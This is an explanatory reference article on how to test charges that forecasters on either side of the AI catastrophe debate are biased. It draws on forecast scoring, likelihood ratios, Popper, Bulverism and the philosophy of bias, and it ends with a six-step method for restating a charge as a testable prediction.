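# Testing charges of bias in the debate over AI forecasts

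## What people claim when they call an AI forecast biased

People disagree widely about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity. Some well-informed people put the chance at one in ten or higher, while others think it is too small to plan for. Much of the argument is about the technology, but a good deal is about the forecasters. Critics attribute the high estimates of concerned forecasters to anxiety, a desire for meaning or group loyalty, and the low estimates of skeptical forecasters to denial or normalcy bias, the tendency to underrate a disaster because life has so far gone on as usual.

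Each of these is a bias charge, a claim that a psychological or social cause pushes a person's or group's forecasts in one direction. Such a charge may well be true, but whether anyone can find out depends on how it is worded.

### Charges from both sides

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (4 February 2026) lists six stages that recur in prophecies of the end of the world, from a corrupt present through tribulation to utopia, and finds the same six in warnings about AI. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a related complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei takes the risks seriously but warns against "doomerism", which includes "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI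 ‘will test’ humanity*, dates the piece to 26 January 2026.

Salvaggio (2025) discusses group loyalty in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, published on 6 October. He compares a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across nearly all tasks) to a church service for another person's faith. People there who raise doubts first apologize for sounding like skeptics, and Salvaggio interprets the apology as showing commitment to "the group bond". He also says that these people are well-meaning experts, not cynics or frauds.

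The most psychological version of the charge appears in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post about the forum LessWrong, where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. The post suggests that some people who talk of doom may be projecting a fear of death, or a trauma from before they could speak, onto the world. The writer, a member of that community since 2011, is unsure that this is happening and grants that the underlying problem is real.

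On the other side, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg argued in VentureBeat in late 2025 that talk of an AI bubble is "a societal defense mechanism". He says people fear losing their place as the cleverest things on the planet, and that denial is the first stage of grief. In February 2026, Matt Shumer's essay *Something Big Is Happening* compared the moment to the early days of COVID. Westenberg recounts in *Everything is (going to be) awesome* that Shumer told friends and family outside the technology business that they were in the "this seems overblown" phase, which is close to accusing them of normalcy bias without using the term.

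AI researchers have also been accused of bias, and for longer. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an article by an AI researcher, gives "cultural and historical" reasons why colleagues don't worry about human extinction. According to the article, several waves of hype had come to nothing by 2012, so most researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and dismissed outsiders who did ask. Ethics Unwrapped discusses a book which argues that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and agrees with its authors that "various psychological factors" are driving researchers, executives, investors and governments to press on recklessly.

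Rosenberg and Mounk both direct their charges at people who doubt that AI is advancing. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk finds "AI denialism" in a large share of the coverage at outlets such as The New York Times and NPR. Neither charge applies to someone who expects very capable AI within a few years but thinks catastrophe unlikely.

### The three parts of a charge

A complete charge of bias names a cause, the direction in which it pushes the forecast, and a person or group whose forecasts show the error. "Anxious people overrate the risk from AI" has all three.

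| Charge | Cause | Direction of error | Person or group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thelot | Repressed ancient anxieties | Implied: too much alarm | "AI doomers" |
| Amodei | Quasi-religious thinking | Too high: doom as inevitable | Unnamed "voices" of 2023–2024 |
| Salvaggio | Faith and group loyalty | Too high | The AI risk community |
| *Consider chilling out in 2028* | Fear of death, early trauma | Too high | The community around LessWrong |
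| Rosenberg in VentureBeat | Fear of losing "cognitive supremacy" | Too low, about AI's abilities | Society at large, unnamed pundits |
| Shumer, as Westenberg reports | None given | Too low | Friends and family outside tech |
| *Facing AI extinction* | Professional habit after failed hype | Too low | Most AI researchers |
| Ethics Unwrapped | "Various psychological factors" | Towards recklessness, with no forecast mentioned | Researchers, executives, investors, governments |

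Five of the eight leave at least one part blank or vague, and each gap leaves out something an investigator would need.

A charge of bias needs to name a cause, so that people who have more of it can be compared with people who have less, and a group, so that there are forecasts to check. When no group is named, readers supply their own target. Amodei didn't name the voices he was criticizing, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei is striking down "anyone who speaks too plainly". Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* raises the same difficulty from the skeptical side. In it, the lawyer Richard Stevens responds to another article by Rosenberg, "The rise of AI denialism", and objects that it "names not one such human". Stevens also points out that the article shifts between "denialism" and "denial".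 Denialism is the rejection of established facts, while denial is a common reaction to discomfort, so evidence of denial is not evidence of denialism. The distinction is especially important for catastrophe forecasts, because a future catastrophe is not an established fact that anyone could reject.

The direction of a bias is the easiest part of the charge to overlook, because the name of the bias often seems to indicate a direction when it doesn't. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), by the cognitive scientists Davies and Roy-Stang, discusses the availability heuristic, the habit of judging by whatever comes readily to mind. Someone who has just seen a film about killer robots may overrate the danger of AI, while someone who has seen a hundred company advertisements about rigorous testing may underrate it. No one remembers a human extinction, which also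 pushes the estimate down. Critics can therefore accuse either side of this well-documented bias, but they still have to show which way it pushed the particular people in question.

Even a complete charge of bias leaves open whether the forecast is wrong. An anxious person may worry about a house that really is on fire. A critic who shows that anxiety influenced a forecast has identified a cause, but still has to show the error separately.

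### Bias, noise, ignorance and disagreement

In forecasting, bias means systematic error in one direction. Three other things also make forecasts look odd to an opponent, and weather forecasts show the differences clearly.

A forecaster is biased if, to avoid complaints about wet picnics, they give a 60% chance of rain on days when it rains 40% of the time. Their errors lean one way and would keep doing so over a thousand days. A second forecaster looks at the same chart twice and says 30% the first time and 60% the second. This is noise, because the errors are scattered rather than consistently too high or too low. A third says 20% without the morning's radar image and 70% after seeing it. This forecaster lacked information and used it sensibly once it arrived. Two forecasters with identical charts disagree honestly if they say 40% and 60% because they trust different weather models, and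 neither model has a long enough record to show which is better. Their disagreement can last as long as the evidence remains limited.

These four problems need different remedies. Averaging many independent forecasts cancels out noise, but if all the forecasters err in the same direction, the average will too. New information helps forecasters who are uninformed but may not correct a bias.

Writers on AI often fail to distinguish bias from lack of information and honest disagreement. Amodei says that people who do not build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often a clean-sounding story turns out wrong. The cause he gives is lack of experience, although the complaint sounds like a charge of bias. *Facing AI extinction* makes the reverse complaint, that AI researchers are often ignorant of arguments about the risk. Both could be right, since they concern different kinds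 of knowledge. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which is hostile to the AI industry, reports that critics like itself are accused of being "afraid, under-informed and/or engaging in wishful thinking". Fear and wishful thinking would be biases, but being under-informed would not. The newsletter rejects all three accusations and says that the critics refuse the premise of AI's promoters, which amounts to a claim of honest disagreement. Anyone who charges bias has to rule out both lack of information and honest disagreement.

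### Where normalcy bias comes from

Normalcy bias is a term from disaster research for the tendency to disbelieve or play down warnings. The psychologists Haim Omer and Nahman Alon described it in 1994 as underestimating either the probability of a disaster or the disruption it would bring. Common examples include the thousands of people who stayed in New Orleans as Hurricane Katrina approached, and the experts connected with the Fukushima nuclear plant who were sure that several reactors could never melt down at once.

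Some of the behavior under this heading is less foolish than it looks. In 2001 the sociologist Thomas Drabek reported that most people whom officials ask to evacuate before a disaster check with four or more sources before deciding. Researchers call this milling. It takes time and sometimes leads to deaths, but anyone who has lived through a few false alarms has a reason to check.

Two features of the original setting do not carry over to AI. Hurricanes have happened many times, so people can use past records to judge how seriously to take a warning. Researchers also usually diagnose normalcy bias after a disaster has happened. They seldom study people who ignored a warning and were fine, so the collected examples are bound to show people underestimating the risk. To say that a skeptical forecaster has normalcy bias about AI is to assume in advance that the skeptic is wrong, since the label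 fits only if the risk really is higher than the skeptic thinks.

Disaster researchers also describe the opposite failing, worst-case-scenario bias, in which people treat small departures from normal life as signs of a coming catastrophe. Which of the two labels fits a forecaster depends on the size of the risk, which the two sides dispute.

### Scoring forecasts: a five-question example

When events settle a question, one can measure the direction of error by comparing probability forecasts with a record of what happened. A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) for how likely an event is. The table uses an invented example of three forecasters and five harmful events that might occur within a year. In it, 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it did not.

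| Event | Outcome | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average signed error | | +0.18 | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.208 |

A forecast's signed error is the stated probability minus the outcome. Ada's is 0.6 − 0 = +0.6 for event C and 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for event A. Her five errors average +0.18, so she overrated harm on average. Ben's errors average −0.12, so he underrated it, while Cleo's cancel out to an average of 0.

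Cleo is nonetheless the worst forecaster of the three, as shown by her Brier score, which measures how far off a forecaster was. The score is the average of the squared errors, and lower is better. Squaring removes the sign, so errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. Ada's score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.09) / 5 = 0.142. Cleo's is 0.208, not much better than the 0.25 she would get by answering 0.5 every time. Her forecasts are noisy, but her errors don't tend in either direction. A charge of bias is about whether errors tend in one direction, which the average signed error measures and the Brier score does not.

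Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If Ada is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability happen. Five questions are too few to test this, because she used 70% only once. They are also too few to establish a lean, because one outcome can change the result. If event C had happened, Ada's average signed error would have been −0.02 instead of +0.18, and there would have been no case against her.

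A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. If two in five such harms occurred in past years, 0.4 is a reasonable prior for each new one. Davies and Roy-Stang report that people tend to give such base rates too little weight, though they do not ignore them entirely. The past supplies a prior that most people will accept for hurricanes or house fires, but not for catastrophe from AI. One person starts from the many technologies that did not destroy humanity, and another from the few occasions when a more capable species arrived among less capable ones. They may read the same news with equal care and still reach very different probabilities.

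A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accuracy on short-range forecasting questions. Ben, who has the lowest score, might become one after some hundreds of questions, but not after five. Such a record is evidence of skill at the kind of question it covers, but not necessarily at other kinds.

### The forecast that no one can score yet

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has put the odds of AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026). This forecast is at the center of the dispute, but it can't yet be checked against an outcome because the catastrophe has not happened. The figure as reported also has no deadline, so there is no date on which to judge it right or wrong.

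A deadline would be of limited help. Suppose a concerned forecaster gives a catastrophe a 15% chance by some date and a skeptic gives it 1%. If the date passes without a catastrophe, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0225 and 0.0001. The skeptic has done better, but the outcome barely distinguishes them because both expected it, at 85% and 99%. If the catastrophe happens, the concerned forecaster does better, scoring 0.7225 to the skeptic's 0.9801, but there may be no one alive to calculate the scores.

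Past predictions do not easily solve this problem. Thelot points to a list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, all of which failed. The list does show that people are prone to making such predictions. But anyone alive to check past forecasts of extinction would find only failures, whether the risk had been negligible or people had been lucky.

The remaining evidence is how the same people's earlier predictions about AI turned out and how they change their minds when news arrives. Errors there are only indirect evidence about the larger forecast, since a person can be too optimistic about next year's AI systems and still be right about whether AI will end in disaster.

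## Why a charge that fits every outcome carries no weight

Even a charge that names a cause, a direction and a group may be one that no evidence could count against. The philosopher Karl Popper met this problem in Vienna in 1919, while he was helping the psychologist Alfred Adler with social work among children. Adler traced much of human behavior to feelings of inferiority. Popper (1962) recalls in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* that he once described a case that did not seem to fit this theory, and Adler explained it with the theory at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

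Popper illustrates the problem with an example in which one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dies trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior. The first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Freud's theory explains both men just as easily, the first by repression and the second by sublimation (the redirection of an urge into something admirable). Popper could not think of any behavior that either theory would fail to explain. Admirers considered this the best argument for the theories, but Popper came to see it as their weakness.

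Unlike Adler's theory, Einstein's theory of gravitation made a prediction that could have proved false. It implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars close to the sun should look slightly out of place during an eclipse. If Arthur Eddington's expedition of 1919 had found no shift, the theory would have failed. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if the result could have gone the other way, and that people must agree beforehand which results would refute the theory.

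Arguments about AI forecasts easily take Adler's form. If a forecaster raises her probability of catastrophe after a frightening demonstration, a critic can attribute the change to anxiety, and if she lowers it, the critic can say she could no longer bear the thought. A critic can also say that a skeptic who ignores the demonstration is in denial and that one who studies it and stays calm is rationalizing. Popper also noticed that his Marxist and Freudian friends could explain away any disagreement as a result of class interest or repression. Rosenberg's account of AI skepticism as a stage of grief allows the same response, since its defenders can treat a skeptic's rejection of the diagnosis as further denial.

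A charge that fits every outcome may still be true. Popper thought that Freud and Adler had seen some important things, which might one day belong to a testable psychology, but he objected to counting the thousand cases as support.

### What one observation is worth

Few bias charges would pass Popper's test as it stands, because an anxious person might do almost anything on a given day. A finer measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the charge is true, divided by its probability if the charge is false. A ratio above 1 supports the charge, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves matters where they were. The rule for combining the ratio with a prior is short if one writes probabilities as odds:

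odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a critic thinks there is a 30% chance that anxiety drives the AI forecasts of Ada, the invented forecaster whose probabilities ran high. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Alarming news arrives and Ada raises her forecast. The critic thinks an anxious forecaster would do this 90% of the time and other forecasters would do it 80% of the time, since alarming news is a good reason to raise a forecast. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which raises the odds to about 0.48 and the probability to about 33%. Ada did what the charge predicted, but that barely supports the charge, because other forecasters would probably have done the same.

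In another case, the probability that anxiety drives Ada's forecasts again starts at 30%, but this time the news is reassuring. Ada had said beforehand that this news would lower her forecast, yet the forecast does not move. The critic thinks this would happen 60% of the time with an anxious forecaster and 10% of the time with any other. The ratio is 6, so the odds rise to 2.57 and the probability rises to 72%.

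The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 forecasters like Ada, of whom 30 are anxious in the relevant way and 70 are not.

| Ada's response | Anxious (of 30) | Others (of 70) | Likelihood ratio | Critic's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises forecast after alarming news | 27 | 56 | 1.125 | 27/83 = 33% |
| Does not raise it after alarming news | 3 | 14 | 0.5 | 3/17 = 18% |
| Keeps forecast despite the promised cut | 18 | 7 | 6 | 18/25 = 72% |
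| Lowers it as promised | 12 | 63 | 0.44 | 12/75 = 16% |

The result in the third row depends almost entirely on the 10%, which is plausible only because Ada committed herself in advance. If she had said nothing, a sensible forecaster might well have judged the reassuring news weak and left the forecast alone. If the chance of keeping the forecast were 50% instead of 10%, the critic would end up at 34%. The 10% also has to cover everyone in the other group, including people who keep a forecast out of pride or because they noticed a flaw in the news. A critic who forgets these people will overestimate the strength of the case against Ada.

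A charge of normalcy bias against Ben, whose probabilities ran low, works the same way. If little happens for a year and Ben's forecast stays low, that is weak evidence of bias, since an unbiased skeptic's forecast would stay low too. The critic has stronger evidence if Ben said that a particular kind of accident would double his forecast, but the forecast doesn't change after such an accident happens.

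### Why possible confirmations need possible refutations

The critic's 30% is the average of the places where it might end up. Before the alarming news, the critic expects 83 of the 100 forecasters to raise their forecasts and 17 not to. The average of the two possible results is

0.83 × (27/83) + 0.17 × (3/17) = 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30.

The numbers need no adjusting to make this come out. Write H for the charge, E for the observation, and P(H | E) for the probability of H once E is known. Either E happens or it doesn't, so the cases in which H is true divide into two kinds:

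P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, times the probability of the other given the first. Substituting gives

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

Today's probability equals the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, each weighted by its likelihood. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known concerned forecasters, names this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He points out that when someone is confident of a theory, seeing what they expect can add only a little to that confidence, while the unlikely failure to see it must take away a lot. In the example, the critic's confidence has an 83% chance of rising by about 2.5 percentage points and a 17% chance of falling by about 12.

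An accuser who counts both a rise and a fall as confirmation breaks the rule. Suppose he gives the charge a 30% probability, but would raise that to 40% if Ada raised her forecast and to 45% if she lowered it. If those are the only two possibilities, any weighted average of them lies between 40% and 45%, so it can't equal 30%. Either he should already give the charge more than 30%, or one of the two responses has to count against it.

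An accuser can consistently treat both a rise and a fall in Ada's forecast as support for his charge, provided that an unchanged forecast would lower his confidence in it. Such a charge may be reasonable. He might say, for instance, that Ada reacts to everything. But that is a charge of instability rather than of exaggerating the danger, and he must be ready to drop it if she leaves her forecast unchanged.

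People break the rule without noticing because they see only one response at a time. Yudkowsky takes an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court took a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, because witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. It also took both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt. The court's inference might have sounded tolerable at any single trial, but Spee heard enough confessions to see that the court would have counted any behavior against the accused.

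### Ruling nothing out is different from predicting nothing

A die loaded to favor six can still land on any face. The claim that it is loaded is therefore compatible with every throw, but sixes support it and other numbers count against it. Bias charges are usually like this. Asking only whether a charge "could explain" what a forecaster did doesn't distinguish a charge that favors some outcomes from one that favors none.

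The next table gives invented probabilities for what Ada will do when an ambiguous report comes out. The first charge is that anxiety makes her read ambiguous news as bad news. The second is that anxiety shows in whatever she does.

| | Raises forecast | No change | Lowers forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she is unbiased | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| If anxiety makes her read it as bad news | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
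| If anxiety shows in whatever she does | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Neither charge rules out any outcome. For the first, the likelihood ratio is 2 if Ada raised her forecast, 1 if she left it alone and one third if she lowered it. A critic who starts out 30% confident in the charge would therefore rise to 46%, stay at 30% or fall to about 13%. For the second charge, all three ratios are 1, so a critic who starts at 30% stays there whatever Ada does.

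More observations strengthen the first charge but not the second. A ratio of 1.125 is weak evidence, but ten independent observations of that strength have a combined ratio of about 3.2, which would raise the critic's probability from 30% to 58%. A thousand observations with a ratio of 1 have a combined ratio of 1, which is the arithmetic behind Popper's joke about the thousand-and-first case.

### A bias for every direction

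Few people intend to make a charge that fits every outcome, but it is easier to make one by accident because psychologists have described so many biases, and many of them come in opposing pairs. Normalcy bias and worst-case-scenario bias are one pair, and other pairs would also suit an argument about AI.

| What the forecaster expects or does | Available label | If the forecaster had done the reverse |
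|---|---|---|
| Expects rapid AI progress to continue | Hot-hand fallacy: belief that a streak will go on | Gambler's fallacy: belief that a streak is due to end |
| Changes the forecast a lot after one report | Overreaction to recent events | Conservatism: slow updating on new evidence |
| Assumes most experts share the forecast | False consensus | False uniqueness: belief that one's views are rarer than they are |

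The economist Eugene Fama (1998), in *Market efficiency, long-term returns, and behavioral finance*, complains about the same freedom in research on stock markets. He defends the hypothesis that prices fully reflect the available information against a literature that had collected cases in which prices seemed to respond badly to news. Investors apparently overreacted in some cases, such as when shares that had done worst over three to five years tended to do well afterwards. They apparently underreacted in others, as when prices kept responding to a company's earnings for about a year after the announcement. Fama found the two kinds about equally common, which is roughly what chance would produce if there were no general bias.

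Some cases can be explained as either underreaction or overreaction. When one company buys another, the buyer's shares tend to do poorly for years. Investors may have underreacted to a bad purchase or overreacted to the buyer's strong results beforehand. Fama observes that the same researchers often accept overreaction for one event and underreaction for the next, and count both against efficient markets. He wants them to name a specific alternative whose predictions could fail.

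Fama's own position has a similar weakness. Calling returns abnormal requires a model of normal returns, and he grants that all such models have problems. A defender of efficient markets can therefore blame the model whenever the results seem to contradict market efficiency. Testing a forecaster for bias raises the same difficulty, because it requires some idea of what an unbiased forecaster would have predicted from the same news.

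Krueger and Funder (2004) argue in *Towards a balanced social psychology* that their field looks for failures and so finds too many, some of which contradict each other. One example in their notes is Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger electric shocks. In the two best-known conditions, 63% and 48% obeyed, but the average over all 18 conditions was 37.5%, with a range from 0% to 93%. Someone who knows only the famous versions will overestimate how readily people obey.

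One bias that comes up whenever people judge each other's motives is the tendency to explain behavior by character and neglect the situation. In the original experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. When readers believed that the writers had picked their own side, the two sets of guesses differed by 42.2 points. When they knew that someone else had assigned the side, they roughly halved the difference, to 21.2 points. Whether the remaining difference is an error depends on how much an essay written to order reveals about its writer, and it may reveal something.

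In 2018 Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who has criticized research on biases for decades, accused behavioral economists of what he called a "bias bias". He said they tend to see biases where there are none, partly because they mistake random error for systematic error. His accusation is itself a charge of bias and has to meet the same standard as the others.

Bias researchers have good answers to some of this. In 1996, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who began much of the work, replied to Gigerenzer's earlier criticism that they had always considered mental shortcuts useful, and that some errors persist even when experimenters ask about frequencies, the format Gigerenzer prefers. Opposite biases can also both be real if they occur under different conditions. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that people overestimate deaths from rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimate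 deaths from common ones, such as strokes. Anyone who knows how common a cause of death is can therefore say in advance which error to expect.

Behavioral economists had begun to do the same for markets. In one model that Fama discusses, investors underreact to a single change in earnings because they think it is temporary, and overreact to a run of changes in the same direction because they think they have found a trend. Fama credits the model with testable predictions but argues that some fail. It implies that long runs of good returns should later reverse, yet after stock splits and several other events they tend to continue. A theory of bias that can fail such a test is in a much better position than Adler's. Someone who accuses AI forecasters of bias could make the charge testable by saying, before seeing their forecasts, when they will overreact and when they will underreact.

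### What a proven bias would show

Even if a critic does all this properly and proves that anxiety pushes Ada's forecasts upwards, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In the 1940s C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, named one version of it "Bulverism", after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. As a small boy, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver grows up to make a career of assuming that his opponents are wrong and explaining what caused their error. Lewis argued that one must show that a person is mistaken before explaining the mistake. If a man says that he has plenty of money in the bank and you suspect wishful thinking, you have to check his sums, because examining his psychology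 won't settle whether he is right.

Byrd's *The Bias Fallacy* makes the same point about online arguments. It also denies that bias makes error more likely, on the grounds that a good study of smoking and cancer is "biased" towards relevant evidence and ignores the subjects' favorite colors. But the charges against AI forecasters allege systematic error, and selecting relevant evidence is not a systematic error. If the forecasters do have the alleged bias, their forecasts are less reliable, and a listener should take that into account.

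How much weight a charge of bias carries depends on whether the forecaster is offering testimony or an argument. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen. You are at a music contest and think Kirsten clearly played better than Aksel. The man next to you disagrees, and you then learn he is Aksel's father.

Likelihood ratios measure the effect of discovering the father's bias. Someone who missed the performances might give each player a 50% chance of having been better. If a neutral listener who is right four times out of five says it was Aksel, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the probability that Aksel was better rises to 80%. The father would say it was Aksel 99% of the time if Aksel had been better and 95% of the time if he had not, so the ratio is about 1.04 and the probability rises only to 51%. His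 bias makes his praise nearly worthless as evidence for Aksel, but it doesn't turn the praise into evidence for Kirsten, which would push the probability below 50%. In the same way, proof that anxiety drives the concerned forecasters would remove a reason for believing them without giving any reason to think the risk is low, and proof of normalcy bias among skeptics would not show that the risk is high.

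A known bias can even strengthen testimony that goes against it. The father says that Kirsten played better in 5% of the cases where it is true and 1% of the cases where it isn't. The ratio is 5, so if he says it, the probability that Kirsten was better rises to 83%. Someone known to be easily alarmed deserves more attention than usual when they say that a danger has shrunk, and so does a habitual skeptic who becomes worried.

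If the father instead points out that Kirsten left out a whole page of the score, it no longer matters much that he is Aksel's father, because anyone with a recording can check. Much the same is true of AI. When Hinton gives his odds of catastrophe, a listener who cannot follow his reasons has to rely on his judgment, so evidence that something distorts it would be relevant. But the strength of an argument about why powerful AI systems might escape control depends on its premises, whoever makes it.

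An arguer's bias can still matter. Biased people tend to share the arguments that suit them, so the collection may mislead even if each argument is sound. Ballantyne mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer will find experts for her side. The juror may discount those experts for that reason, even if none of them is personally biased. The remedy is to look for the arguments that the lawyer left out.

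### Deciding who is biased

Aksel's father is an easy case, because hardly anyone doubts that parents favor their children. Ballantyne doubts that we are often in a position to make such a judgment about people who disagree with us. He considers four ways of reaching it.

The crudest argument that an opponent is biased is that I am right, my opponent is as clever and well-informed as I am, and so bias must explain the mistake. Anyone could dismiss any opponent this way, even one who knows far more. A better way is to show that the opponent has conclusive evidence and still rejects the conclusion, as members of the Flat Earth Society do. Ballantyne accepts this method but thinks it seldom applies, and it would be hard to argue that the evidence about AI catastrophe is that strong in either direction.

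Two ways to argue that an opponent is biased remain. The first is to point to a factor that tends to distort judgment, such as fatherhood, and show that it applies to the opponent. But one also has to look for anything that might counteract it. If Aksel's father judges music contests for a living and has trained himself not to favor his own students, the inference is much weaker. Similarly, a critic who points to a forecaster's anxiety would need to ask whether the forecaster knows about it and corrects for it. The second way is to reason that one of us must be biased and that it isn't me.

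Psychologists have found that people are bad at this last judgment. They see much more bias in others than in themselves, which is called the bias blind spot. One reason is that people judge others by their behavior but judge themselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal a bias. Another is that people assume they see the world as it is, so they think anyone well-informed who disagrees must have something wrong with them. In an experiment that Ballantyne cites, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than students who supported it did.

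Ballantyne compares us to a pilot above 10,000 feet who knows that thin air can impair her thinking without her noticing. Her fuel calculations would look fine to her whether or not she was impaired, so she needs an oxygen detector, and rechecking the sums isn't enough. The comparison seems fair, but it applies to the accuser as well as the accused. It gives both of them a reason to be less confident, and an onlooker can't use it to tell which of them is biased.

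The philosopher Thomas Kelly addresses the same problem in his 2022 book *Bias: A Philosophical Study*. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. Recognizing such a departure requires knowing the standard. A referee's calls can be checked against the rulebook, but the correct answer about AI catastrophe is in dispute. Who looks biased therefore depends on how large one thinks the risk is, as with the label of normalcy bias.

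Kelly describes a process in which the rich get richer: people with accurate views about a topic tend to judge correctly whom to trust on it, which makes their views more accurate, while people with biased views trust the wrong sources and their views get worse. If this is right, an unbiased person is better placed to spot bias in others. But the reviewer objects that being reliable is not the same as having good reasons. He imagines a man with an inborn sense of direction who doesn't know he has it. Blindfolded at a party, the man correctly points north, but from his own point of view he is guessing. In the AI debate, both camps have the same feeling that their views are the accurate ones, whichever camp is right.

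Christensen's solution is to require an independent reason, meaning one that does not rest on the reasoning behind one's own view. "He's Aksel's father" is an independent reason, but "She thinks AI will kill us, so she must be anxious" is not, because it depends on having already decided that AI won't kill us.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander is skeptical of ordinary arguments about bias. He points out in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) that one can find a bias for either side of any question. Someone might support a colony on the moon because of science fiction, or oppose it because they dislike technology, and if no suitable bias exists, one can make one up. It is also unclear whether the person with more at stake deserves more distrust. A tobacco executive has a motive to call cigarettes safe, but an immigrant who is strongly affected by immigration policy may also know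 more about it than the average citizen. Both considerations apply to the staff of AI companies, who have money and careers at stake but also see the technology up close.

Alexander still allows some bias arguments. He thinks it is fair to mention a bias if doing so tells people something new, such as that a drug's maker paid for the study of it. It is also fair if someone has measured the bias, or if there is a less biased source to turn to. And he encourages people to look for biases in themselves, since they have less reason to invent one and can read the other side's best arguments if they find it. Most charges of bias in the AI debate do badly by these standards. People who worry about AI already know that critics think they are anxious, and skeptics have already heard that they are in denial. Less biased sources are also hard to find, because nearly everyone who has studied the question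 closely has a job, a reputation or a circle of friends that depends on the answer.

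## How to restate a charge as a prediction

Most charges of bias in the AI debate are too vague to test, but many contain a testable claim. The six steps below are one way to extract it. They are this reference's synthesis, not an established method, although several borrow from published advice.

1. Name the group, the cause and the direction of the error.
2. Write down the strongest rival explanation, meaning the best account of the same forecasts that involves no bias.
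3. List what the charge predicts and what the rival predicts.
4. Strike out whatever both predict.
5. Before looking at any results, fix the measure, the threshold and the result that would count against the charge.
6. Apply the same test to the accuser's own side.

### Extracting the claim without changing it

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, faced a similar problem because many predictions about AI were too vague or too philosophical to check. They advise looking for the most reasonable testable version of a claim. In 1961, for example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could never recognize the truth of a certain sentence about itself. Armstrong and Sotala extract the prediction that self-reference will cause trouble in advanced AI and that programmers will have to deal with it. This claims much less than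 Lucas did, but *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that a claim narrowed in this way is more likely to be true.

The person restating a charge can easily cheat. Schopenhauer's guide to winning arguments recommends stretching an opponent's claim until it is easy to attack and narrowing one's own until it is safe. Thelot's charge that AI warnings express "repressed ancient anxieties" could be stretched to "everyone who fears AI is mentally ill", which is false, or narrowed to "some people who worry about AI are anxious", which is almost certainly true. A fair version between these two is that concerned forecasters overrate frightening events, and that the most anxious of them do so the most.

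Armstrong and Sotala accept that an author may disown the extracted version of a prediction, but still consider it useful. That is reasonable in a survey of old predictions, but less so when testing an accusation. If Thelot rejects the restatement, a failed test refutes only the restatement, so it is worth first asking the accuser whether it is accurate.

A charge of bias also needs to explain how the motive affects belief. Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties affect beliefs, warns in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that such claims become circular without a concrete mechanism. The accuser says that people believe something because it is useful to them, and the only evidence is that it would be useful. Kahan's examples of mechanisms include searching for evidence that suits you and giving such evidence too much credit. These lead to different predictions. A forecaster who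 reads only alarming articles but weighs them fairly should become less alarmed after reading some reassuring ones, while a forecaster who distorts whatever she reads should not.

The error must also be in the probabilities, not just in the warnings. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, give the example of doctors reading mammograms. If missing a cancer is much worse than ordering a needless examination, doctors should refer women whose chance of cancer is low. Most of those women will turn out to be healthy, even though the doctors have not overestimated their chance of cancer. Similarly, someone who campaigns loudly about a 5% risk of catastrophe may not be overestimating that risk.

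### Choosing the rival explanation

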